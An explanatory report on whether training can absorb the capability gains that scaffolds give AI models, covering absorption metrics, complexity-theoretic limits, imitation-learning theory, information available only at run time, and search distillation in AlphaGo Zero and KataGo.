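# Whether training absorbs the capability gains that scaffolds give AI models

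## What a scaffold adds, and what it means for training to absorb it

A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that surrounds an AI model and calls it many times during one task. It keeps a record between calls, selects the text that goes into each one, and may give the model tools such as a search engine or a terminal. The same model often does much better inside a good scaffold than alone. Training can sometimes move part of that gain into the model, so that it performs nearly as well without the scaffold. Researchers call this absorption or internalisation, and their results differ widely on how much of the gain is absorbed.

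Whether training absorbs a scaffold's gains matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as mount a cyberattack, because testers often use a scaffold to bring out the model's full ability. If later training absorbs the scaffold's contribution, a newer model may soon match today's scaffolded score on its own, and may score higher still with the same scaffold. This affects whether such a test gives an upper or a lower bound.

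### From one forward pass to a working loop

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations a single pass can do in sequence. If a model is asked whether 7,387 is prime and its next token must be yes or no, it has to do all the arithmetic in one pass.

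A chain of thought loosens that limit. The model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each token it writes becomes input to later passes, so it can try one divisor after another and build on earlier results. This takes longer, because a thousand tokens of reasoning take a thousand passes.

A scaffold organises many such stretches of writing from outside. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) describes it as leaving the underlying model fixed, calling it repeatedly, maintaining state, and choosing later queries based on earlier answers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), treats an "agent" as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness into six parts: what the model can observe, what goes into its context (the text supplied in a call), the control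 loop, the permitted actions, the stored state, and the checks.

In a small coding task, for example, a user reports that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2028. The scaffold sends the model this report with a list of commands it may issue, and the model replies with a command to search the code for the date-checking function. The model has only produced text, so the scaffold runs the search and calls the model again with the output appended. The model then outputs a command to open the file, and after the scaffold returns the contents, it writes a change. The scaffold applies the change and runs the program's tests. One fails because the new code also accepts 29 February 2100, a date that does not exist. The scaffold includes the error message in the next call, the model corrects the rule for century years, the tests pass, and the loop stops. The whole task takes perhaps five calls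 and some thousands of forward passes.

Training can plausibly put habits into a model. *EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that have the same tools for fixing a bug but different habits. One patches the apparent fault immediately, while the other traces the code, reproduces the failure and checks that the repair breaks nothing else. The failed test for the year 2100 is different, because it provided information that the model got only because something ran the code. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction: planning and self-checking can move into the weights (the numbers that define the network), but live access to the outside world cannot. A better model might know the rule for century years and never need that test, but it would still need tests for code it had not seen before.

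### What different scaffolds supply

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list tool access, memory management, voting among samples, self-critique and calls to other models among the functions of scaffolds. Most of the evidence on absorption concerns three structures: search over candidate answers, splitting work among roles, and checking with retries. These structures supply different things, some of which are easier to train into a model than others.

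Search means generating several answers, or several partial answers, and keeping the most promising. It adds computation and needs a selection signal that separates good candidates from bad ones. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is about 83%. But a scaffold that picks one of the five answers at random is right only 30% of the time. Any accuracy above 30% comes from the selector, which may be a majority vote or a verifier (a program or model that judges whether an answer or a step is correct).

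When a scaffold splits work among roles, each role gets its own call and a fresh context, without the false starts that accumulate in one long piece of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues used a simple version for mathematics. One model writes a short plan as the "planner", then the same model works out the solution as the "solver" in a new call containing the problem and the plan. This raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 25.6% to 43.5% on four sets of competition problems. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the planner could write up to 4,096 tokens in addition to the solver's limit of 8,192. If the roles go to different models, the scaffold also adds those models' knowledge.

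The calendar example was a case of checking with retries. A check supplies a selection signal, and if it involves something outside the model, such as running code or querying a database, it also supplies outside information. *Voyager* describes a well-known scaffold of this kind for the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes small programs to act in the game, and the scaffold returns the game's feedback and any execution errors so that GPT-4 can try again. Programs that work are added to a library of skills, and another component proposes what to try next. The scaffold uses GPT-4 without fine-tuning. A model can also check its own answer without tools, which adds no outside information but may still help where judging an answer is easier than producing one.

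### The training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects inputs with the outputs it wants and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those outputs more probable. To absorb a scaffold this way, the developer runs the scaffolded system on many problems, keeps the successful runs and fine-tunes on their transcripts. The transcripts may need editing first. When Dou and colleagues trained a model on unedited transcripts, it cited instructions and called tools that had existed only in the old scaffold. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it ran out of turns in 19.4% of cases, compared with 6.1% after training on rewritten transcripts.

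Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another model or system, the teacher. If the student learns only from the teacher's text, this is supervised fine-tuning on machine-made examples. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the student answers with only the question in its context. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that also has the scaffold's plan or retrieved material in its context. It computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer, and training reduces the average divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The student learns to write, from the question alone, what the original model would have written with the scaffold's help.

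Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to copy. The model makes attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely, so the model can find procedures that nobody demonstrated. However, the reward usually comes at the end of an attempt and gives little information about which step earned it. A developer can also run reinforcement learning with the scaffold in place. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may gain from training its Claude models inside Claude Code, its own coding scaffold, and adjusting each to suit the other, though their data can't show whether it does. This kind of training could tie a model more closely to one scaffold, which is nearly the opposite of absorption.

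### What "absorbed" can mean

The most modest claim is that the same model, after training, writes out the scaffold's steps in its own output. It plans, drafts, checks and revises in one long chain of thought instead of in separate calls. For example, Zhao and colleagues used a scaffold for predicting criminal charges that retrieved similar past cases and put them into the context. Late in training, with no cases in the prompt, 97.5% of the sampled chains of thought still cited a specific earlier case as evidence, compared with 5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model had learned the form of reasoning from precedent but had no database of cases to draw on, so the cases it cites may not be real.

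A stronger claim is that the trained model gives the better answer without writing the steps. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let *h*_θ be the function that a model with weights θ computes, and let *P*(*h*_θ) be the function that results when some procedure calls the model, perhaps many times. New weights θ′ internalise the procedure if *h*_θ′(*x*) = *P*(*h*_θ)(*x*) for every input *x* and the new model takes less time to run than the procedure. Both models must belong to the same class, in practice the same architecture and size, whereas distillation in general allows them to differ. Agreement on every input is very demanding, so the paper adds a looser version in which the new model and the procedure need only have nearly the same average error on a stated distribution of problems. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose network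 learned to predict the outcome of its own tree search, fits this pattern. A model that writes out every step as slowly as the scaffold did would not meet the definition, although it would satisfy the more modest claim.

Training is also said to have absorbed a scaffold when a developer's next model does without the scaffold that the last one needed. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, verification and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers increasingly train into models through practice in interactive environments. But the next model may also be larger and trained on different data, so its success alone does not show that anything passed from the scaffold into the weights. Whether anything did matters a great deal to someone asking if a given model can learn what its scaffold does, though it may hardly matter to someone forecasting what public models will be able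 to do.

### The absorption share and its pitfalls

A simple ratio helps in comparing experiments. The absorption share is the trained model's gain over the underlying model, divided by the scaffolded system's gain over the same model:

share = (trained model − underlying model) / (scaffolded system − underlying model)

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems alone and 50% inside a scaffold, and that after training it solves 42% alone. Training has then absorbed (42 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 60%, of the scaffold's gain. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) uses a similar measure for an image-generating model, the "signed internalization gap". This is the score after training, with the scaffold's learned skills removed, minus the score of the original system with those skills. The gap was +0.50 points, so training slightly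 more than made up for the missing skills. A difference is more stable than a ratio when the scaffold's gain is small, but it doesn't show how large that gain was.

The share is easy to misread. Apart from the invented example, the scores below come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-8B on predicting criminal charges and classifying chemical reactions.

| Task and training | Model alone | In scaffold | Trained, alone | Share |
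|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30 | 50 | 42 | 60% |
| Charges, distilled from scaffold | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 288% |
| Charges, reinforcement learning without scaffold | 55.3 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 145% |
| Reactions, distilled from scaffold | 30.1 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 124% |
| Reactions, reinforcement learning without scaffold | 30.1 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 122% |

Two of these rows have a share above 100% even though training did not use the scaffold, because the model had learned the task by practising on 10,000 labelled examples. Using the scaffold in training therefore added less than a point on chemical reactions. It added more on criminal charges, where distillation from a teacher that had the correct label in its context, and no scaffold, reached 64.3, about five points below distillation from the scaffold. Still, the 288% is sensitive to small changes in the scaffolded system's score, because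 the scaffold's own gain was under five points. If that system had scored two points lower, the share would have been 485%. Such figures need a control like the one Dou and colleagues ran. Training on successful runs from their plain starting scaffold raised the pass rate by 1.9 points, while training on the same number of runs from the improved scaffold raised it by 10.9.

A larger student distorts the share in another way. If the student in the invented example were a bigger model that scored 40% before any training on the scaffold's output and 42% afterwards, the share measured against the small model's 30% would still be 60%, even though training added only two points. This matters for the results of Gai and colleagues, who put Qwen3-1.7B in a tree-shaped scaffold for competition mathematics. The scaffolded system reached 43.6%, a student of the same size levelled off near 36%, and a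 student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Some of the larger student's gain was presumably due to its own mathematical ability, so the calculation should include its score before training.

A stronger teacher has a similar effect. Dou and colleagues raised the student's pass rate from 46.5% to 52.4% by replacing their Qwen model with the stronger GLM-5.3 as the source of demonstrations, while keeping the scaffolds and the 1,752 tasks the same. Their main result also depended on other models, since Claude Opus 4.7 designed the improved scaffolds and GLM-5.2 rewrote the runs. When the Qwen model did all this work itself, the gain on familiar kinds of task fell from 10.9 points to 6.1, and the gain on unfamiliar benchmarks disappeared.

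The share of a scaffold's gain that a student recovers is informative only alongside the number of tokens or calls each system uses. Gai and colleagues needed 85 model calls per problem to reach 43.6%, while the student answered in a single run. A student that recovers half the gain with a small fraction of the computation may be the better system when both are given the same amount, if it is sampled many times and the answers are put to a vote. The share can also overstate what training absorbed, because a trained model that writes a far longer chain of thought gets part of its improvement from the extra computation. Scaffolds also differ greatly from one another in cost, and Gundlach and colleagues found cases where changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper.

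### Where the idea came from

Using a slow procedure to train a fast one is older than language models. Tsilivis and colleagues trace it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its quick evaluation of a position to match the result of looking several moves ahead. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) named the modern form expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A tree search, the "expert", finds better moves than the network can alone. The network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then guides the next search, making it stronger.

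Around 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar cycle for reasoning in general. In the first step, amplification, a model is called many times on pieces of a question, which produces a better answer than a single call could. In the second, distillation, a new model is trained to give that answer directly, and the cycle repeats. Part of the appeal was safety, since people could inspect and judge the individual steps. Board games have a firm check on whether search has improved play, because the rules settle who won, but there is no such check on whether dividing an open-ended question into parts has improved the answer.

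By 2023 language models had improved enough that AI safety researchers were debating online whether hand-built scaffolds would be needed. One critic knew of no task, except contrived ones, where splitting work into sub-processes beat a good prompt, and expected end-to-end reinforcement learning to overtake such designs. Another participant offered the Minecraft agent Voyager as a counterexample, because it could not work without its control flow and removing components made it worse. This participant granted that end-to-end training might well produce a better Minecraft player, but argued that training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody would get a scaffold working first. The critic wondered whether that was only because outsiders cannot train GPT-4 and so build scaffolds around it, whereas OpenAI would simply train the model on the task.

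Christiano disagreed with the critic and predicted that the gap between a model's immediate answers and what it achieves with chains of thought, tools and decomposition would keep growing. He also expected models to answer more and more questions of any fixed difficulty in a single shot. Both predictions can hold if problems that are hard one year become easy the next, while scaffolds keep helping with those that are still hard.

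## What theory says a model can do without its scaffold

Christiano predicted that scaffolds would keep helping with the hardest problems of the day. If they do, the reason may be that developers have not yet trained the right habits into their models. It may also be that no training could replace the scaffold, because the computation does not fit into the model. Gai and colleagues proved that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, a trivial model inside a simple search scaffold can solve a problem that no model of fixed depth can solve alone, even with a short chain of thought.

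### Finding a route by asking about single links

Directed reachability is the problem of deciding whether you can get from one point, *s*, to another, *t*, by following one-way links between points. Gai and colleagues use it as a stand-in for step-by-step reasoning, where each point is a state of the partial solution and each link is a valid next step.

The model in the construction only answers whether there is a link from *u* to *v*. The scaffold runs a breadth-first search, which explores every point one step from *s*, then every point two steps away, and so on. It stores a visited set (every point reached so far) and a frontier (the points reached in the latest round).

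One example has six points, *s*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *t*, with the links *s*→*a*, *s*→*b*, *a*→*s*, *b*→*c*, *c*→*t* and *d*→*t*. In each round, the scaffold queries links from the frontier to unvisited points.

| Round | Frontier | Questions to the model | Links found | Visited set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s* | *s* to *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *t* (5) | *s*→*a*, *s*→*b* | *s*, *a*, *b* |
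| 2 | *a*, *b* | *a* and *b* to *c*, *d*, *t* (6) | *b*→*c* | *s*, *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 3 | *c* | *c* to *d*, *t* (2) | *c*→*t* | *s*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *t* |
| 4 | *t* | *t* to *d* (1) | none | *s*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *t* |

The frontier is then empty and the search stops after 14 questions. Since *t* is in the visited set, the answer is yes. Without the link *b*→*c*, the search would have stopped after 11 questions with the answer no, even though that link touches neither *s* nor *t*. The model's job is equally easy in both cases, and the scaffold supplies the memory and the procedure that combine its answers. The first part of the theorem generalizes this to any graph with *N* points, for which the scaffold needs at most *N*² questions and memory proportional to *N*.

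### Why a model of fixed depth falls short

The second part concerns a model that has to give the answer itself, from the whole graph. It relies on three classes of problems.

AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Looking up whether two points are linked is in AC⁰, because a circuit can test every pair of points in parallel, checking whether it is the pair in question and whether it has a link, and then combine the results with one OR gate.

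TC⁰ adds a kind of gate to these circuits that switches on when at least a set number of its inputs are on, so the circuits can count and take majorities. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers that mostly compute weighted sums and comparisons. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce such a network. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought tend to place them inside TC⁰.

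NL contains the problems that a machine with very little memory, growing only as the logarithm of the input length, can solve if it is allowed lucky guesses. For reachability, such a machine starts at *s*, then repeatedly guesses the next point and checks the link. It stores only its current point and a count of steps. Reachability is also among the hardest problems in NL, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it. The possible states of the machine that solves the other problem become the points, its legal moves become the links, and the question becomes whether a route leads from the starting state to an accepting one.

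If TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in NL, as conjectured, then they cannot solve reachability, and neither can a fixed-depth transformer that answers without a chain of thought. Gai and colleagues extend this to a transformer that first writes a chain of thought of logarithmic length (at most about *c* log₂ *n* tokens, for some constant *c*).

The proof works by counting the chains that such a model could write. With an alphabet of two symbols and *c* = 3, an input of 1,000 bits allows a chain of 30 symbols, so there are 2³⁰ possible chains, or about *n*³. (A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would raise the exponent from 3 to about 50, which is enormous but still polynomial.) A circuit of polynomial size can therefore check every possible chain separately, testing whether the model would have written each of its tokens and whether it ends in a yes. An AND gate combines the tests for each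 chain, and an OR gate combines the results for all the chains. These gates add only two layers to the circuit, so a model with such a short chain can still compute only what TC⁰ circuits can.

Suppose a model of this kind solved reachability on every graph. Then a TC⁰ circuit could solve it too. Translating any NL problem into reachability takes only an AC⁰ circuit. Placing that circuit in front of the TC⁰ circuit would give a TC⁰ circuit for every problem in NL, which would contradict the conjecture.

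### Worst cases, fixed depth and an open conjecture

This conclusion does not depend on the training data or the training method, so better distillation cannot change it. However, it is a claim about all graphs of all sizes. A model that fails on some graphs may still be right on nearly every graph in a test, and for any fixed graph size, a large enough network can be right every time.

The model in the construction also contributes very little, because it only reads one bit that an ordinary program could read just as easily. All the difficulty lies in the scaffold's code. In a scaffold for mathematics or programming, by contrast, the model judges whether one step follows from another, which is often the hard part. The theorem shows that combining easy model calls can achieve more than the model can alone, but it doesn't estimate how much of a real scaffold's gain comes from this.

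The impossibility result depends on the depth being fixed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows as log *n* can solve graph connectivity, because the length of the routes can double at each stage. A network that has worked out which points lie within two steps of each other can combine these routes to find the points within four steps, then eight. Ten doublings cover any graph of 1,000 points, and 20 cover a million. A wide network with dozens of layers could therefore in principle handle quite large graphs, and the impossibility appears only as the graphs keep growing while the depth stays the same.

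A model's depth can also change after pretraining. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, altered a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so that the middle 12 of its 24 layers could run several times before it answered. Given a list of who passes to whom, the model had to start at a named person and follow the passes for a set number of steps. Shapiro first trained it with a grade for every intermediate step, and it learned to take one step per loop. It kept doing so when only final answers were graded. On problems of more than ten steps it scored 53%, against 2.5% for a model of the same size that Shapiro had trained to write the steps out. But its accuracy held up only to about 1.5 times the number of steps it had practised, even though the loop could run for longer.

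The conjecture that NL does not fit inside TC⁰ was unproved when Gai and colleagues published in October 2026, but it may not stay open for long. That month OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how much time certain logic problems require, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. In November they proved a lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication requires. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in the field. A proof of the conjecture would make the theorem unconditional. A disproof would mean that small, shallow circuits for reachability exist, though training might still fail to find them.

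### What longer chains of thought can do

The theorem covers only very short chains. An earlier paper, Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), shows that if the chain can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the ones an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Breadth-first search runs in polynomial time, so a model with a long enough chain could write out the whole search and would not need its scaffold, which would be absorption with written steps.

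*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) also proves, without relying on any conjecture, that longer chains let transformers solve strictly more problems. If *r*(*n*) is at least *n*, chains of *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that chains of *r*(*n*) steps cannot, however small ε is. The proof uses the fact that a chain can reproduce *t* steps of an ordinary computation in about *t* tokens, while an ordinary computation can reproduce a chain of *t* tokens in at most about *t*³ steps. A classical theorem states that computations with more time can solve more problems. Together, these results show that chains of length *t*⁹ can solve problems that chains of length *t* cannot. Padding the inputs with blank symbols then lowers the exponent from 9 to 1+ε. So for any cap of this form that a developer puts on chain length, some problems require a slightly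 longer chain. The proof shows only that these problems exist, not whether solving them would be useful.

In practice, the first obstacle is context length. On a graph that is a single line of 1,000 points, the scaffold described above requires 499,500 questions. At five tokens per question, a written record would take about 2.5 million tokens. The scaffold needs to keep only three lists of 1,000 bits and a few counters between rounds, and can discard the rest. A model that could see the graph would avoid writing most of this record by noting only the links it found, but this doesn't work for scaffolds whose calls contain long arguments. Gai and colleagues estimated that one run of a 40-call scaffold for olympiad proofs used about 1.4 million tokens, over five times their available context window.

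The other obstacle is that training may not find suitable weights, even though the theorems on long chains show that they exist. Tsilivis and colleagues illustrate this with parity. Suppose the input is 100 random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones at ten secret positions is odd. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions, and a guess with nine of the ten right predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so the labels give no signal that a guess is close. Learning the rule directly from labelled examples is computationally hard, although a small network can represent it.

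The problem becomes easier if the training data also include the running result after each secret position, because each step then depends on only one new bit and the network can find the positions one after another. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns parity this way, and that it ends up giving the answer in a single pass if training then removes these written steps one at a time. The steps led to a skill that direct training would have missed, which is a point in favour of absorption.

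The experiments used a related task, keeping a running total that wraps round like a clock. As training removed steps from a chain of 25, accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different mix than the training data, probably because the network had found shortcuts that use its parallel computation and work less well on unfamiliar inputs. The steps were hardest to absorb when the total wrapped at a prime number.

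### Copying a teacher that the student cannot represent

Most attempts at absorption train a student model on transcripts from the scaffolded system, its teacher, so the theory of imitation learning applies to them. The best-known problem in that theory is that errors can compound. The student sees only the situations that the teacher gets into during training. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation it hasn't trained on, and it may get every later step wrong. With an error rate of ε per step, the expected number of wrong steps over *H* steps can therefore grow as *H*²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected number could be about five, compared with 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated. The classic remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher correct it in the situations it reaches.

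In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) doubt that compounding errors are the main problem for language models. Earlier theory had shown that, with the usual training objective, copying a fixed set of demonstrations is as good in the worst case as learning from corrections, provided that the student can represent the teacher. To test this, they improved a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original, which ensured that the student could represent its teacher. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and training on the student's own attempts added nothing. When the demonstrations came from a far stronger model instead, the student fell well short of its teacher.

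A scaffold can create the second situation even when teacher and student share the same weights. The reachability theorem describes an extreme case, in which the model answers questions about links but could never represent the search built around it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved how much error this can cause. In their theorem, the teacher is always right, and the student could always be right too, by a different method. Let *C* be the largest ratio between the probability that the best possible student gives some answer and the probability that the teacher gives it. In the worst case, the error after *N* demonstrations is at least of the order of *C* log|Π| / *N* (until it reaches its maximum), where |Π| is the number of strategies open to the student. Suppose a scaffolded system nearly always solves a problem through a search that the student cannot carry out, but one time in 1,000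 uses a plain method that the student could learn. Then *C* is about 1,000, and only about ten of every 10,000 demonstrations show a method the student can learn.

Training on the student's own outputs can avoid this shortage. In on-policy distillation, the method that Zhao and colleagues used, the teacher's probabilities are used to score what the student writes. The student then gets feedback on methods it can carry out, even if the teacher rarely uses them. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works if the teacher's scores follow the real reward, or depart from it only in ways that the student cannot imitate. For instance, if the teacher gives short answers higher scores but every student that solves the problem has to write long ones, the bias makes little difference to which of those students scores best.

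A small geometric example shows how training a student to imitate a teacher can fail. The teacher aims at (−2, 2) with some random scatter, and a shot earns a reward if its second coordinate is not negative. A student that can move only its second coordinate settles on (0, 2) and succeeds 97.7% of the time. If the student's two coordinates must be equal, the closest it can get to the teacher is (0, 0), where it succeeds half the time. It would succeed almost always if it aimed at (2, 2), which is further from the teacher. The choice of teacher also matters in real models. One 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score on competition mathematics from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another teacher of the same size raised the same student's score to only 27.1%.

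On-policy training is limited too, because it can reinforce a good answer only if the student sometimes produces one. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for finite data weakens as good answers become rarer in the student's initial output.

A noisy teacher is another reason to train on the student's own outputs. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the student could represent a perfect teacher but sees only a version that makes random errors on a fraction η of its steps. To match the perfect teacher from fixed transcripts, the student needs a number of transcripts that grows exponentially with their length once η exceeds roughly one over that length. At a 1% error rate, only about one in 23,000 transcripts of 1,000 steps contains no errors. If the student can act and query the noisy teacher at each step, the data it needs grows only polynomially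 with length. They say this explains why on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning even when teacher and student have the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage in their tests, and the two findings are consistent only if the teachers in studies that did find one were noisier or harder to represent.

Transcripts from scaffolds are often long and contain mistakes, since scaffolds are meant to let models retry, so on-policy training looks attractive for absorbing the scaffolds' gains. But the teacher's scores that it needs for the student's answers can be hard to get. Zhao and colleagues had them because their scaffold only added text to the teacher's context. A scaffold that makes 85 calls and merges the results does not directly provide a probability for an answer that the student wrote in a single pass. A developer can use reinforcement learning instead, but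 its feedback is much sparser.

### Observations that exist only at run time

Everything so far concerns computation, which a bigger model, a longer chain or better training might supply. A scaffold also provides some information that nobody had when the model was trained and that the prompt does not contain.

Suppose that, given everything in the prompt, a new program will pass its test on a live server with probability 0.7. A model that cannot run the test does best by always predicting a pass, which is right 70% of the time. A scaffold that runs the test is right every time. A larger model or a longer chain of thought cannot raise the 70%, because everything the model writes depends only on its weights, the prompt and chance. This limit does not depend on any conjecture from complexity theory, and it holds for average cases as well as worst cases.

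Training on the scaffold's transcripts can make matters worse. A student that copies them exactly will write "passed" in 70% of its runs and "failed" in the other 30%, regardless of what the server would have done. Its statement is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The model that kept citing earlier criminal cases after losing access to the database had learned something similar. Sriraman and colleagues point to the same mismatch in robotics, where a human demonstrator has more sensory input than the learning robot.

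Some tool results are not information in this strict sense. In the calendar example, if the code and the test were both in the model's context, the failure for 29 February 2100 followed from text the model had already seen. With a long enough chain of thought, it could have worked through the program line by line and found the fault. Running the code was a quick and reliable way to do that computation. But no amount of reasoning from the prompt will produce the current state of a server, a user's reply or the contents of a web page that changed this morning.

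Training can make such observations less useful. If a better model could tell from the code alone that the test had a 0.99 probability of passing, running the test would add one percentage point of accuracy instead of 30. The next model's training data may also include a web page from last month, but it cannot include one published on the day the model is used.

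## Board games: search trained into a network

A tree search for Go or chess adds computation but no outside information. Both players see the whole board, and the rules fix the result of every move, so anything the search discovers already follows from the position the network takes as input. Two versions of a program can also play each other thousands of times, which measures gains more reliably than most tests of language models do.

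### Elo ratings and tree search

The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A 200-point deficit gives an expected score of about 24%, and a 400-point deficit gives about 9%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate tournaments are not directly comparable.

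Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in the Go programs below, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It relies on a network with two outputs: a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every point taking the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but that have had few visits. The chess engine that Braun (2026) describes in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* uses

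*U* = 1.5 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *N* is the number of visits to the position. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, B has 10 visits and 0.15, and C has 10 visits and −0.20. The sums *Q* + *U* are then 0.21 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.07 for C, so the next simulation goes to B. If the averages stay the same, the counts after 1,600 simulations will be roughly 570, 1,000 and 30, so the search will favor B even though the network's first choice was A.

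### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used no human games. It played against itself, spending about 0.4 seconds on 1,600 search simulations before each move. For every position it stored π, the share of search visits that each move had received. When a game ended, the program scored it by the rules of Go and labelled each stored position with *z*, which was +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 otherwise.

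Training then adjusted the weights θ so that the network's move probabilities *p* came closer to π and its value *v* came closer to *z*. It did this by minimising the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π_a log *p*_a + *c*‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves *a*. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when *p* equals π. The third, with a small constant *c*, discourages large weights and so reduces overfitting. In the example with three moves, π is about (0.36, 0.62, 0.02), and the cross-entropy would fall from 1.22 to 0.74 if the network learned to output these shares. It would then favour B immediately, with no search at all.

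The improved network guided the search in the next round of games. With better candidate moves and more accurate evaluations of positions, the search found improvements that earlier searches had missed, and these became the next training targets. This is expert iteration applied to Go. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, 100 games to 0.

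### The network with and without search

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. They entered the full program, which combined this network with search, in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. They also entered the network by itself, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. The network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185.

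AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015, rated 3,144 in the same tournament, using a tree search on 176 graphics processors. The newer network was only 89 points behind without looking ahead, which gives it an expected score of about 37%. AlphaGo Fan's own networks were weaker, so this doesn't mean that the newer network had absorbed the gains that search would give an equally good network.

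The 2,130-point Elo gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search implies that the network alone would win about 5 games in a million against the version with search. Nobody measured that rate directly, since it would take about 200,000 games to see a single win. It is inferred from results against programs of intermediate strength, some of which are far apart in rating. AlphaGo Lee rated 1,119 points below the next program up, AlphaGo Master, which implies about one win in 630 games. The calculation also relies on strength being transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin. Part of the gap also comes from thinking time, because the version with search had five seconds, over 12 times as long as the searches that supplied the training targets.

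KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, plotted the ratings of several KataGo networks against the amount of search, measured in visits per move. Each network's rating rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the visits. Stronger networks had higher lines of similar shape, so search added about as much to them as to weaker networks.

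They estimated that KataGo's strongest network at the time played like a weak professional without search. Eight playouts (simulations) per move added about 325 points, and 512 playouts added about 1,762, which put the program more than 600 points above the best human. Each doubling between 8 and 512 playouts added about 240 points. For an older network, their extrapolation from 1,600 to 80,000 visits implies about 150 points per doubling, so the returns may shrink somewhat as search increases.

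A direct match gives firmer evidence of how much search a network can absorb. Wang and colleagues played the same strong network, without search, against the older one searching with 1,600 visits per move. The stronger network had about 30 times as much training but won only 27 of 3,200 games.

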